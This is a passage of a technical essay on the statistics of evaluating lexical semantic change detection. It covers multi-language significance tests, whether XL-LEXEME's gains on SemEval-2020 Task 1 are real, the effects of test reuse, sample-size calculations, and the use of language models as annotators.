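Bonferroni's method supports a gain in at least two languages, and Fisher's supports a gain in at least three. Fisher's method is often more powerful because it adds up moderate evidence from several languages, but it requires independent datasets. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, many of them correlated, with no real differences. Fisher's method produced at least one false gain 23% of the time, compared with 5% for Bonferroni's. Fisher's method is suitable for the SemEval languages because they have separate words and texts. The three rankings in RuShiftEval use the same 99 nouns, so they would need Bonferroni's.

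Dror and colleagues also applied the analysis to two part-of-speech taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages. Simple counting gave 11 languages with a significant difference, Bonferroni gave 6 and Fisher gave 16. Fisher's 16 cannot all be wins for MIMICK, which had the higher accuracy in only 13 languages. Of Bonferroni's six, MIMICK was more accurate in Hungarian, Chinese and Czech, and less accurate in Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. The p-values evidently came from two-sided tests, which detect a difference in either direction, so counting one system's wins would require one-sided tests.

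For SemEval-2020 Task 1, the main difficulty is getting small p-values, since a gain is rarely significant when each language has only 31 to 48 target words. Even a significant gain in all four languages would support a conclusion about only those four. Replicability analysis doesn't treat the languages as a sample, so it provides no margin of error for a fifth language.

### Choosing languages that differ

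To support claims about untested languages, a test needs languages that differ in ways that could affect the systems. Linguistic typology, the study of how languages vary in structure, can help identify them. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a system has to find where each word begins and ends. A Finnish noun has many more forms than an English one, so its uses are harder to collect under one dictionary entry. The four SemEval languages all use the Latin alphabet. Phan-Tat and colleagues list possible sources of trouble in other languages: splitting text into words, word forms, spelling and the supply of historical texts.

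Related languages often share such properties through inheritance, so they add less information than unrelated ones. The design effect used earlier for tweets about the same target gives a rough estimate of the reduction. Suppose scores in two languages of the same family have a correlation of .5, and scores in unrelated languages have none. The four SemEval languages would then be equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × .5), or 1.6, independent languages. Adding more Indo-European languages could never raise this above two. The 41 languages in *DHPLT* would be equivalent to about 19 if the 12 families were equal in size. The correlation of .5 is a guess, and the existing datasets differ in too many other ways to estimate it.

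Results in one language also do not reliably predict results in others with similar structure. MIMICK was tested on 23 languages chosen to cover a variety of structures, especially in how words are formed. Hungarian, Tamil and Basque all build long words by adding one ending after another, yet MIMICK was 3.1 points ahead in Hungarian, 3.4 behind in Tamil and 1.6 behind in Basque.

*DWUGs-IT*, by Cassotti, Basile and Tahmasebi, provides the one direct check of how well scores in several languages predict the score in a new one. It extended the DIACR-Ita data and tested the multilingual model XL-LEXEME on Italian, after earlier tests on several other languages. The model's correlations for graded change had ranged from .567 in Norwegian to .851 in Russian. In Italian the correlation was .51, below that range. Cassotti and colleagues consider this similar to the earlier results, and it may be,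 since with 26 words the 95% interval runs from about .13 to .76. They also suggest that the Italian labels put the model at a disadvantage. Here too, the labelling method had changed along with the language. The annotators had grouped all of a word's older senses together, so a shift among those senses did not count as change, though XL-LEXEME might detect it.

### Which claims need many languages?

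A claim that a system ranks nineteenth- and twentieth-century German words well needs only German data. Results from one language can also be enough to refute a general claim. The Russian results, for example, show that static vectors don't always perform best. Some findings apply to any language because they are purely mathematical, such as the proof that rare words appear to change more.

To show that a method works for European languages with plenty of historical text, researchers need to test it on several of those languages, and the datasets since 2020 partly meet that need. They need broad coverage if they call a method "language-independent" or recommend it for languages it hasn't been tested on. Four related languages are very little evidence for either claim, however large their word lists.

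Someone who cares about one particular language can label some words in that language, which takes less work than covering many languages. If UG_Student_Intern's system scored .527 on 50 Portuguese words, the 95% interval would run from about .27 to .71. That is still wide, but it is narrower than the range of .01 to 1 that we could predict for its Portuguese score from the four SemEval languages.

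## Were the gains on SemEval-2020 Task 1 after 2020 real?

Researchers have kept testing systems on the four word lists from SemEval-2020 Task 1, and the best scores in English, German and Swedish are now far above those of 2020. Most of the rise comes from one model, XL-LEXEME, which Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023) trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The table gives correlations for Subtask 2.

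| System | English | German | Swedish | Latin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UG_Student_Intern, the 2020 winner | .422 | .725 | .547 | .412 | .527 |
| Temporal Attention, 2022 | .520 | .763 | – | .565 | – |
| XL-LEXEME, 2023 | .757 | .877 | .754 | −.056 | .583 |
| XL-LEXEME with APD, 2024 | .886 | .839 | .812 | .231 | .692 |

Temporal Attention is a version of BERT that accounts for when a text was written. The last row comes from Periti and Tahmasebi, who tested several models under the same conditions. They also listed the 2023 scores as the best that supervised systems (those that learn from labelled examples or dictionaries) had reached with APD.

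XL-LEXEME's 2023 result was only .056 above the 2020 winner's on the competition's measure, the average score over four languages. That difference is about two thirds of a standard error. XL-LEXEME made large gains in the three modern languages, but its Latin score fell below zero and cancelled most of them.

### How XL-LEXEME works

Cassotti and colleagues started from XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages. They trained it further on three collections of examples, each consisting of a word in two contexts and a label for whether the meaning is the same. The model reads the two sentences separately, with markers around the target word, and turns each into a vector. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

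ℓ = ½ (y δ² + (1 − y) max(0, .5 − δ)²)

where δ is the cosine distance between the two vectors, and y is 1 if the meaning is the same and 0 if it is different. A pair with the same meaning has a loss of .08 at a distance of .4 and no loss at a distance of 0, so training pulls its vectors together. A pair with different meanings has a loss of .08 at a distance of .1 and none beyond .5, so training pushes its vectors apart until they are far enough away.

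To score a target word, Cassotti and colleagues sampled 200 sentences from each period, calculated APD, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Their model reads sentences separately, so it can compare all 40,000 pairs after processing only 400 sentences. A model that reads both sentences of a pair together would have to process every pair. They also trained a model of this kind, and its average of .571 was not significantly different.

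The extra training teaches the model which differences between contexts matter. Kutuzov and colleagues examined the errors of ordinary language models and found that these models' vectors also reflect grammar. In Periti and Tahmasebi's tests with APD, XLM-R without the extra training scored .444 in English, .264 in German and .257 in Swedish, while XL-LEXEME scored more than .8 in each. Some of that gap may come from model size, because XL-LEXEME was built on a larger version of XLM-R than the one they tested.

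Labelled examples seem to account for much of the progress since 2020. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) groups earlier English scores by whether the systems used labelled word-in-context examples or dictionaries. XL-LEXEME and SDML, which used such resources, scored .757 and .774. The best listed score without them rose from .436 in 2020 to .571 in 2021, a gain of less than one standard error.

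### Could the gains be luck?

Fisher's transformation, used earlier for the interval around a single correlation, can also compare two correlations. It converts the English scores of .422 and .757 to .450 and .989, a difference of .539. If the two systems' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(2/34), or .243, so the gain is 2.2 standard errors.

| Language | 2020 winner | XL-LEXEME, 2023 | Difference in standard errors | With the correction for rank correlations |
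|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .422 | .757 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| German | .725 | .877 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Swedish | .547 | .754 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Latin | .412 | −.056 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

A difference of 1.96 is significant at the usual level. Cassotti and colleagues used the same transformation in their own tests and also found that XL-LEXEME was significantly better than the 2020 winner in English and German but not in Swedish.

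Treating the systems as independent is probably too cautious, because both ranked the same words. If their English rankings correlated at .5, for example, the English gain would be about 2.8 standard errors. Calculating the exact figure requires both systems' scores for every word.

The three modern languages together give stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Adding their differences, measured in standard errors, and dividing by √3 gives 3.3, which is very unlikely to be luck. With Latin included, the figure is only 1.8. Leaving out a language after seeing its result is risky, but there are reasons to treat Latin separately: its labels are the least reliable, and Cassotti and colleagues note that XLM-R had seen little Latin and that none of the word-in-context data was in a similar language. The results therefore support the claim that XL-LEXEME is better than the 2020 winner only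 for modern languages.

There is little evidence of progress in Latin. Temporal Attention's score of .565 is only 0.6 standard errors above .462, the best score in the organisers' table.

### Does the improvement appear on other data?

Cassotti and colleagues also tested XL-LEXEME on the 99 Russian nouns of RuShiftEval. Without training on Russian words labelled for change, it averaged .802, the same as the competition's winner, GlossReader, which had trained on them. Further training on those words raised XL-LEXEME's average to .825, but this was not significantly better than the two leading teams' scores.

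Periti and Tahmasebi's comparison of four models supports the same conclusion. With APD and each model's standard settings, XL-LEXEME had the highest score in all eight languages. Its average, which gave more weight to larger sets of words, was .751, compared with .449 for BERT. Some of the leads were small, such as .731 against .689 in Chinese.

The same study also tested the models without ranking the few dozen target words, by comparing their distances with human ratings of thousands of individual pairs of word uses. The correlation with these ratings, averaged over the languages tested, was .358 for BERT and .568 for XL-LEXEME. XL-LEXEME therefore seems to be better at the judgment that the change scores are based on. The pairs still involve the same few target words, so they are not thousands of independent observations.

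Swedish and Russian both help test how far the training carries over. The word-in-context data contained no Swedish, yet XL-LEXEME scored .754 on Swedish. Cassotti and colleagues suggest that it benefited from related languages in the data, Danish and Norwegian.

These results make it unlikely that XL-LEXEME's lead is an accident of which words are on the SemEval lists. But some of the lead may come from detecting polysemy rather than change, since APD can also give polysemous words high scores. The lead also may not carry over to a full vocabulary, where XL-LEXEME with APD ranked known changes poorly.

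### What public labels allow

The gold labels have been public since 2020, so researchers can score as many versions of a system as they like and publish the best. The UiO-UvA team averaged .37 during the competition. In the phase that followed, it averaged .62, the highest score of any team and higher than XL-LEXEME's average three years later.

The team's published results show where .62 could come from. They cover four combinations, BERT or ELMo with either APD or prototype distance. Each combination averages between .39 and .41 when used for all four languages, but taking the best one for each language gives .62. Identifying the best one requires the gold labels, and Kutuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make this choice in a realistic setting. They proposed averaging APD and prototype distance instead, which with ELMo gives .45 over the four languages.

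Periti and Tahmasebi's study shows an even larger effect from the choice of layers. BERT processes text in 12 successive layers, and researchers can take a word's vector from any of them. With APD, the English correlation ranged from .358 for the first layer to .684 for the fifth. The last layer, which is the usual choice, scored .563. They also tried all 781 combinations of two, three or four layers. For WiDiD, a method that groups a word's uses in each period and compares the groups, the best combination scored .760 in English, while the last layer alone scored .385. Using the gold labels to choose layers can therefore raise a score by more than the difference between the 2020 winner and XL-LEXEME. Periti and Tahmasebi did not present .760 as progress, and no combination was consistently best across languages and models.

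Even without deliberate tuning, luck raises the best published score as more systems are tested, just as it raised the top score among the 33 teams. If 20 later systems all had a true English correlation of .422 and made independent errors, the best of them would score about .65 on average.

XL-LEXEME is less open to this objection than most systems. Cassotti and colleagues did not train it on any SemEval labels, and they chose its training settings using held-out word-in-context examples. They knew from earlier work that APD often did well on these lists. But choosing APD leaves far less room for a lucky result than choosing among 781 combinations of layers, and it cannot explain the Russian scores.

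### Why reports of the same method disagree

XL-LEXEME's English score rose from .757 in 2023 to .886 in 2024, although the model had not changed. For the 2024 score, Periti and Tahmasebi used later versions of the labels, which included more human judgments and covered 46 English words instead of 37, 50 German instead of 48, and 44 Swedish instead of 31.

The input also differed. Cassotti and colleagues sampled sentences from the full texts, while Periti and Tahmasebi used the sentences that the annotators had judged. Using the annotated sentences allows a cleaner comparison of models, but it also makes the task easier, because if a sense happened to be unusually common in that sample, both the gold score and the system's score would reflect it. A historian who starts from the full texts has no such advantage. For these reasons, .757 is the fairer figure to compare with the 2020 winner's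 .422.

The 40 Latin target words stayed the same, yet XL-LEXEME's score on them rose from −.056 to .231. That increase would be only 1.3 standard errors if the samples were independent, but both scores came from the same words and model, so the choice of sentences is a likely cause.

Other differences have no known cause. Periti and Tahmasebi collected English results from studies that had used BERT with APD under similar conditions. Four studies reported .489, .514, .546 and .571, but a fifth reported .706. Periti and Tahmasebi concluded in 2024 that the disparity "cannot currently be explained", even though Tahmasebi was also an author of the fifth study. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is .217, nearly two thirds of XL-LEXEME's gain over the 2020 winner. Luck in the choice of target words is unlikely to explain it, because these studies used largely the same list.

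Studies have since disagreed in a similar way about XL-LEXEME itself. Ezoe and Hisano (2026), in *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes*, tested it with APD on 46 English words and got .706, compared with Periti and Tahmasebi's .886. The German results were close (.815 and .839). Ezoe and Hisano first removed the main direction that all the vectors shared, which may account for some of the English difference.

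Historians have had the same problem with older methods. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (Zichert and Simons, 2026) describes a 2019 study of the word "racism" in which models trained on the same texts gave different results depending on their design and settings.

Schlechtweg and colleagues built their common benchmark partly because studies had used different label versions, ways of preparing text and measures, which made results hard to compare or reproduce. The University of Stuttgart's *Word Usage Graphs* page lists at least three German datasets for the same two periods, with about 63,000, 10,000 and 3,500 judgments. If a paper reports a German score without naming the version, readers cannot tell which other scores to compare it with.

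The safest evidence of a gain comes from testing both systems in one study on the same words, labels and sentences, as Periti and Tahmasebi did with XL-LEXEME and BERT. Comparing a new system's score with a figure copied from an older paper does not guarantee that these match.

### Smaller gains claimed in 2026

Several recent papers propose new ways to turn XL-LEXEME's vectors into a change score. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, argue that APD can overlook a small new group of uses because it averages over all pairs. Their alternative, SAMD, matches each earlier use with one later use, starting with the closest pair, and averages the distances between matched uses. A new sense raises the score because its uses have no close matches in the earlier period.

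Across seven languages, SAMD averaged .694 on vectors compressed into fewer dimensions, compared with .635 for APD on the full vectors. If each list had about 40 words and the two measures made independent errors, this difference would be about one standard error. The errors are surely not independent, since both measures used the same model and words, so a paired comparison might well find the difference significant. However, .694 was the best of 16 combinations of measure and vector type.

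In Periti and Tahmasebi's tests, ordinary APD with XL-LEXEME averages about .69 over the same seven languages, so two reported scores for the old measure differ by as much as the claimed improvement. Ezoe and Hisano tested a closely related measure, which matches earlier uses with later ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It scored only .012 higher than APD in both English and German, though they didn't compress the vectors as Goworek and Dubossarsky did.

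SAMD's advantage also appears with other models, which is a better argument for it. With multilingual models that had no word-in-context training, SAMD and a simpler variant averaged about .40 on the full vectors, while APD and prototype distance averaged about .35. A small real advantage is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Ezoe and Hisano proposed CUSP, a method that groups a word's uses in each period and traces how the groups move. In English, it scored .746 (95% interval .536 to .883), compared with .706 for APD (.482 to .853). In German, both scored .815. Ezoe and Hisano claim only that CUSP is competitive at measuring how much words changed. Its intended advantage is that it also shows when a change happened and which passages illustrate it.

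*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* reports, less cautiously, that converting BERT's vectors into features people can interpret slightly improves detection. The best version scored .667 in English, and the unconverted vectors scored .645 with the same distance measure. With 37 words, the difference is less than a fifth of a standard error if the errors are independent. Two of the four versions did worse than BERT on every distance measure. These scores don't show that the method detects change better, though it may still be useful if the features help explain a change.

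Other systems from 2026 use no vectors and score much lower. Phan-Tat and colleagues state that they were not trying to set a record with their method, which is based on grammatical relations. Their eight versions averaged between .096 and .239 over the four languages, and the count baseline averaged .144. The best version's lead over the baseline is less than one standard error if the errors are independent. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) compares the roles that words play in the situations a text describes. It reports .249 and calls this "much higher" than the count baseline's English score of .022. With 37 words, the 95% interval around .249 runs from about −.09 to .53. Neither result shows that the method is better than counting neighbouring words, although a linguist may find the output of either method easier to check.

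### Current large language models

The latest published score for a large general-purpose language model on these data appears to be GPT-4's .818 in English, from Periti and Tahmasebi's study. They tested GPT-4 only in English because of its price and limited access. No scores seem to have been published for the much stronger models of 2026, so the best published results are weak evidence of how well current AI could do this task.

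*The BD-LSC Dataset* tested GPT-4o on only ten words with slang and standard meanings. On one measure, GPT-4o averaged about 90% when given examples, compared with 77% for an older BERT model. On another measure, both averaged 76.6%. Ten words are too few to compare the models reliably, and GPT-4o is no longer current.

Newer models may also have seen the SemEval labels and individual human ratings in training, since both have been online for years. GPT-4 judged one pair of sentences at a time, so memorizing which words had changed would have helped it little, but memorizing the ratings could have helped.

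### Lessons from rebuilt test sets

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have built new tests to study the effects of test reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to make new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images in use for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in largely the same order, and gains on the old tests corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their lead.

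Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to noise in the human ratings used to select the new images. After they corrected for this noise, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), also found little evidence of substantial overfitting from test reuse.

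*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on new problems written in the style of a popular mathematics test. Some models were up to 8 percentage points less accurate on the new problems than on the original test, and several model families seemed to have adapted to the original. The strongest models showed little sign of this.

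The reassuring results came mostly from large tests, and the same amount of reuse can inflate the best score far more on a small test. If 1,000 equally good models with a true accuracy of 90% made independent errors on the 10,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 test, the best would be expected to score about 91%. If 1,000 equally good systems with a true correlation of .422 made independent errors on 37 words, the best would be expected to score about .77, slightly more than XL-LEXEME did.

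Rankings are also less stable with so few words. If two systems have true correlations of .635 and .694, as the averages for APD and SAMD might suggest, and make independent errors, the weaker system would score higher about 35% of the time on a new list of 37 words and about 2% of the time on a list of 1,000. If the true correlations were .422 and .757, it would score higher about 2% of the time even with 37 words. The ImageNet experience therefore gives some reason to trust large gaps between systems for semantic change, but very little reason to trust the small gaps that separate recent methods.

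One large gap on SemEval-2020 Task 1 can be checked against RuShiftEval, which is close to a rebuilt test. The UWB team entered both tasks with static vectors. XL-LEXEME scored higher than UWB in English, German and Swedish, and in all three Russian rankings, where the smallest gap was .809 against .533. The Russian words were new and the labels came from a different procedure, so this is a harder test of the two systems' order than a second English list would have been. Most of the methods that have since claimed gains of a few hundredths have had no comparable check.

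## How could a small shared task support stronger claims?

Before annotating anything, the organisers of a shared task can work out how many words their test needs to detect a gain of a given size.

### How many words are enough?

Rearranging the formula for the largest margin of error, 1.96 × √(.25/n), gives the number of words needed for a chosen margin M:

n = 1.96² × .25 / M²

A margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 words, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. For Subtask 2, a margin of about .10 around a correlation of .5 requires roughly 250 words.

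Comparing two systems on the same words requires another calculation. Give each word a 1 if only system A is right, −1 if only system B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is A's lead. If the true lead is δ and the systems differ on a share d of the words, each number has a variance of d − δ², or simply d if the systems are equally good. A lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if the systems were equally good. For 80% of samples to pass that threshold, the true lead must lie another .84 standard errors above it:

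δ = 1.96 √(d/n) + .84 √((d − δ²)/n)

n = (1.96 √d + .84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

If the true lead is 5 points and the systems differ on a fifth of the words, the required test set size is (1.96 × .447 + .84 × .444)² / .05², or about 625 words.

| True lead | Systems differ on 10% of words | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 155 | 235 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 940 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |

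McNemar's exact test needs slightly more items. Card and colleagues simulated a case from the bottom row, in which one system leads another by 2 points and the two differ on 10% of items. With 500 items, the test detected the lead about a quarter of the time, and the significant results overstated it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80%. They advise organisers of new shared tasks to base the size of the test set on the smallest gain it should detect.

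Miller applies similar reasoning to graded scores and suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test. In the worked example behind this figure, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions. But the example uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference, when its assumptions imply 1/12. With the correct variance, about 730 questions would be enough.

Organisers can avoid much of the labelling if they wait until the teams have submitted. A word on which two systems give the same answer doesn't affect their comparison, whatever the right answer is. Of the 625 words in the example, annotators would have to label only the 125 or so on which the systems differ. The saving shrinks as more teams enter, because almost every word will get different answers from at least two systems. The partial labels are also of little use to later researchers.

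*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) studies a related way to reduce the effort needed when people rate the systems' outputs. Its methods concentrate the ratings on the stronger systems as the evaluation proceeds. The paper tests them in simulations on existing data and warns that raters may gradually change their standards as the outputs they see improve.

### More words or more uses per word?

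Suppose organisers test n words with m uses each and score a system on every use. The variance of its average score is roughly

(b + w/m) / n

Here b is the variance between words and w is the variance between uses of the same word. Adding uses of each word reduces only w/m, while adding words reduces the whole expression. This is the design effect from the stance example in another form, with r = b/(b + w).

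The table assumes that b is .05, w is .15 and the organisers have the resources for 2,000 uses. In the last two columns, finding each word, checking it in dictionaries and cleaning its sentences also takes a fixed share of those resources, equal to 30 uses.

| Uses per word | Words, no fixed cost | Margin of error | Words, with fixed cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 14.0 points | 8 | 15.6 points |
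| 40 | 50 | 6.4 points | 28 | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 3.5 points | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 62 | 8.8 points |

More words are always better unless each added word requires a fixed amount of work. In that case, the best number of uses per word is √(wF/b), where F is that fixed work measured in uses. In this example, it is √(.15 × 30/.05), or about nine.

Label noise can also outweigh the advantage of testing more words. The formula assumes that errors average out, but in Subtask 1 a threshold turns each word's sample into a single label, which may be wrong. Suppose half the words have gained a sense that makes up 10% of their later uses. With 100 uses per period and a threshold of five, the procedure misses 2% of these changes. With 25 uses and a threshold of three, as in the later German study, it misses 54%, so 27% of all labels are wrong.

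If only system A classifies a word correctly, a wrong label gives the point to system B. If a share e of the labels are wrong, and A's lead is the same on changed and stable words, the measured lead is 1 − 2e times the true lead. With 27% of labels wrong, a true lead of 5 points would be measured as 2.3. Annotators could label four times as many words with the smaller samples, but the test would need about four and a half times as many to detect the lead. The errors would also favour systems that rarely predict change, because every error labels a changed word as stable.

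Existing datasets divide their annotation budgets very differently. In the common benchmark that Schlechtweg and colleagues assembled, the English data have 40 words with an average of 189 uses each, and the Spanish data have 100 words with 40 uses each. Both received between 600 and 750 judgments per word, which is about 15 per use in Spanish and about four in English. The higher number per use in Spanish leaves fewer gaps between groups of uses.

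Organisers must also decide how many people should judge each item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model that answers like the human raters and a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered. For accuracy on a set of possibly toxic comments, 500 ratings, one per comment, were enough to separate the two. On conversations rated for safety, separating them took 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation.

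The same study shows how results change when the analysis accounts for one person rating many items. With 5,000 ratings of the conversations, treating ratings of different items as unrelated gave a p-value of .019, while allowing for shared raters gave .045. For the toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, allowing for shared raters raised the required number from 500 to 2,500. Nine people made the English judgments in the benchmark, so their habits could affect many words.

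### Better analyses of the same answers

Paired tests are the easiest improvement. If two systems' scores have the same variance and correlate at .5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of words would. Pairing requires each system's answer to every word, which organisers seldom publish in full. It can't correct wrong labels or an unrepresentative word list, and may only make a misleading difference look more certain.

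Organisers could also replace strict ranks with groups of statistically tied systems. The first group would contain the winner and every team that was not significantly worse. With 33 teams, comparing the winner with each of the others takes 32 tests, so a cautious organiser would divide the usual threshold of .05 by 32. A team would then have to be at least 11 words behind the winner to leave the first group, and further behind if it got any words right that the winner got wrong. In SemEval-2020 Task 1, the first group would have included the count baseline, which was 12 words behind UWB.

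A tie means only that the test couldn't separate the systems. The groups can also overlap, because A may tie with B and B with C even though A is clearly better than C.

Hierarchical models combine results from several languages. They treat a system's true accuracies in those languages as draws from a common distribution, and move each language's estimate from its own score towards the overall average. The weight on the language's own score is

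τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across languages and SE is the standard error of the score. UWB's English accuracy was 62%, with a standard error of 8 points, and its average over the four languages was 69%. If τ is 5 points, the English estimate becomes 67% and its margin of error falls from about 16 points to 8, treating the average as known.

The improvement depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from four languages. UWB's four accuracies vary less than they usually would by chance alone, so τ could be zero, but it could also be as high as about 18 points. The model also assumes that the languages are comparable, although the Latin labels came from a different procedure. Pooling can't provide evidence about untested language families.

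Researchers can also use such models for annotators. Card and colleagues fitted them to large sets of human ratings, allowing for differences between items, between raters and in how raters respond to each system. Assuming the variability typical of most of the datasets, the most common design at a 2019 conference, three raters and 100 items, had enough power to detect only differences of at least .2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

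Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the properties of each test item along with each system's ability. In its three-parameter version, a system with ability θ gets an item right with probability

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

The difficulty β shifts the curve, the discrimination α determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Words with high discrimination separate systems best. If a word's discrimination is negative, better systems do worse on it, possibly because its label is wrong.

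This model assumes that a single ability explains performance on all the words and that answers to different words are otherwise independent. It also requires many different systems, but with 33 teams, the three values for each word would be estimated from 33 answers, many of them from similar methods. If most systems relied on word frequency, the estimated ability would partly measure how well they exploited frequency.

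### Language models as annotators

Language models could make much longer word lists affordable. At 640 judgments per word, 1,000 words need 640,000 judgments. If each judgment takes 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model costs $1 per million tokens, the total is $160. Human annotators would cost nearly €130,000 at the 2020 rate.

How well models agree with people depends on the task. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's ratings of 659 word pairs correlated with human ratings at .88 for similarity and .84 for relatedness. Asking for the scores before the reasons lowered the average correlation from .86 to .82, and Grok's correlation for similarity was only .71. Pairs of different words, like these, are probably easier to judge than two uses of the same word in old texts.

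*Beyond frequency measures* (2026) is closer to semantic change detection. Three people and three language models labelled shifts in the meaning of scientific keywords. The people gave the same label only 56% of the time on average, and agreed no more with one another than with the models. The study still concludes that the models were too unstable to replace human labels. When people agree so little, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a model's labels are right. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

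*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between human–human and human–model agreement in coding descriptions of events. But such a comparison may lack statistical power. *ProxAnn* (2025) had this problem when it tested whether models could replace annotators in judging topics. It had one seventh as many topic-level judgments as document-level ones, so the models were less likely to pass the topic-level test.

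For semantic change, the most direct evidence comes from *The DURel Annotation Tool* (Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues, 2023), which describes software that uses XL-LEXEME as an automatic annotator. XL-LEXEME grouped 50 sentences for each of 18 Swedish words, and the researchers compared the groups with a lexicographer's. The adjusted Rand index averaged .343, with perfect agreement (1) for two words and scores of zero or below for eight. In a separate English example, XL-LEXEME correctly separated the sense of *arm* meaning an arm of the sea, but merged the body part with the weapon.

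If XL-LEXEME supplied the labels for a test and was also evaluated on it, it would score 100% despite its errors, and similar systems would benefit too. Suppose a model's labels are right for 80% of words. System S is also right for 80%, and half of its errors are the same as the model's. System T is right for 90%, and its errors are independent of the model's. Measured against the model's labels, S scores 80% and T only 74%, so the worse system ranks higher, and adding more words labelled by the model would make this wrong ranking more certain.

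People can correct for these errors by labelling a random sample of the words. The corrected accuracy is the system's accuracy against the model's labels on all the words, plus the change in its accuracy on the sample when human labels replace the model's. If the human labels are right, this estimate is not biased towards S, even though S and the labelling model share errors.

The correction works best when the model is accurate. Suppose a model labels 2,000 words, people label 200 of them, and the tested system is right for 70%. With the human labels alone, the margin of error is 6.4 points. Adding the model's labels reduces it to about 5.5 points if they match the human labels for 85% of words, and to 3.6 if they match for 95%. Reaching those margins with human labels alone would take about 70 more labelled words in the first case and more than 400 in the second. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026)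 studies such combinations for regression and proposes using a model's probabilities instead of single labels.

Annotators should not see the model's answers, since they might copy its mistakes. Organisers can use a model more freely to suggest words that may have changed, or pairs of uses that need another judgment, as long as people assign the labels.

### Testing validity

Organisers can include control conditions in a task, such as shuffling uses between periods, and publish every system's score on them. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any other skill a test requires. For scanned texts, organisers could score each system on both the raw texts and hand-corrected sentences to show how much scanning errors affect the ranking.

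Organizers can also measure the same construct in more than one way, for instance by labeling each word's change once from ratings of pairs and again from dictionary senses. If both procedures measure change, their results should agree more closely with each other than either does with the number of senses. This is a demanding test for the English list, where graded change already correlates at .72 with the number of senses. Even if the two procedures' results correlated at .85, the 95% interval for 37 words would run from .70 to .93, which includes .72.

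Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to put numbers on these relations. The thesis analyses the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. It uses factor analysis, which explains scores by a few underlying factors:

scores = loadings × factors + error

A loading measures how strongly a subtask is linked to a factor. Two tests of the same ability should both load on that ability's factor (convergent validity), and a test of something else should load on it less (discriminant validity).

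Ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Larger models scored higher on it, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflected size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences the factors directly, and scores follow an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have caused most of the change, although Kearns attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to the inclusion of size.

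Kearns also left out one subtask at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the factors found in the others. The predictions were more accurate than those of an existing method on 12 of the 19 subtasks and had a lower average squared error (1.16 versus 1.47). The difference in error was not significant (p = .637), and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it, so the thesis doesn't establish that its model predicts better than the existing method.

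SemEval-2020 Task 1, with 33 teams and two subtasks, is too small for this kind of factor analysis. The organisers of a small task can still copy the prediction test. They could hold back one language, or a second set of labels, and check whether the ranking on the rest of the data predicts the ranking on the held-out data.

### Can a small test be better than a large one?

Bean and colleagues argue that better sampling can give a small test higher construct validity than a large one. In their review, 39.3% of benchmarks drew at least some items from data that was easy to obtain, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of an exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

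The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose a system is right for 70% of the words in a vocabulary, but for 78% of those that are easy to collect. Testing it on 10,000 of the easy words would give an estimate for the whole vocabulary that is typically off by about 8 points. A random sample of 33 words from the whole vocabulary would have about the same typical error, and a random sample of 150 would reduce it to 3.7 points.

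The advantage is less clear for comparisons between systems. If the easy words raise every system's score by 8 points, the bias cancels out, and the large test will rank the systems more reliably. The ranking is biased only if the easy words raise some systems' scores more than others.

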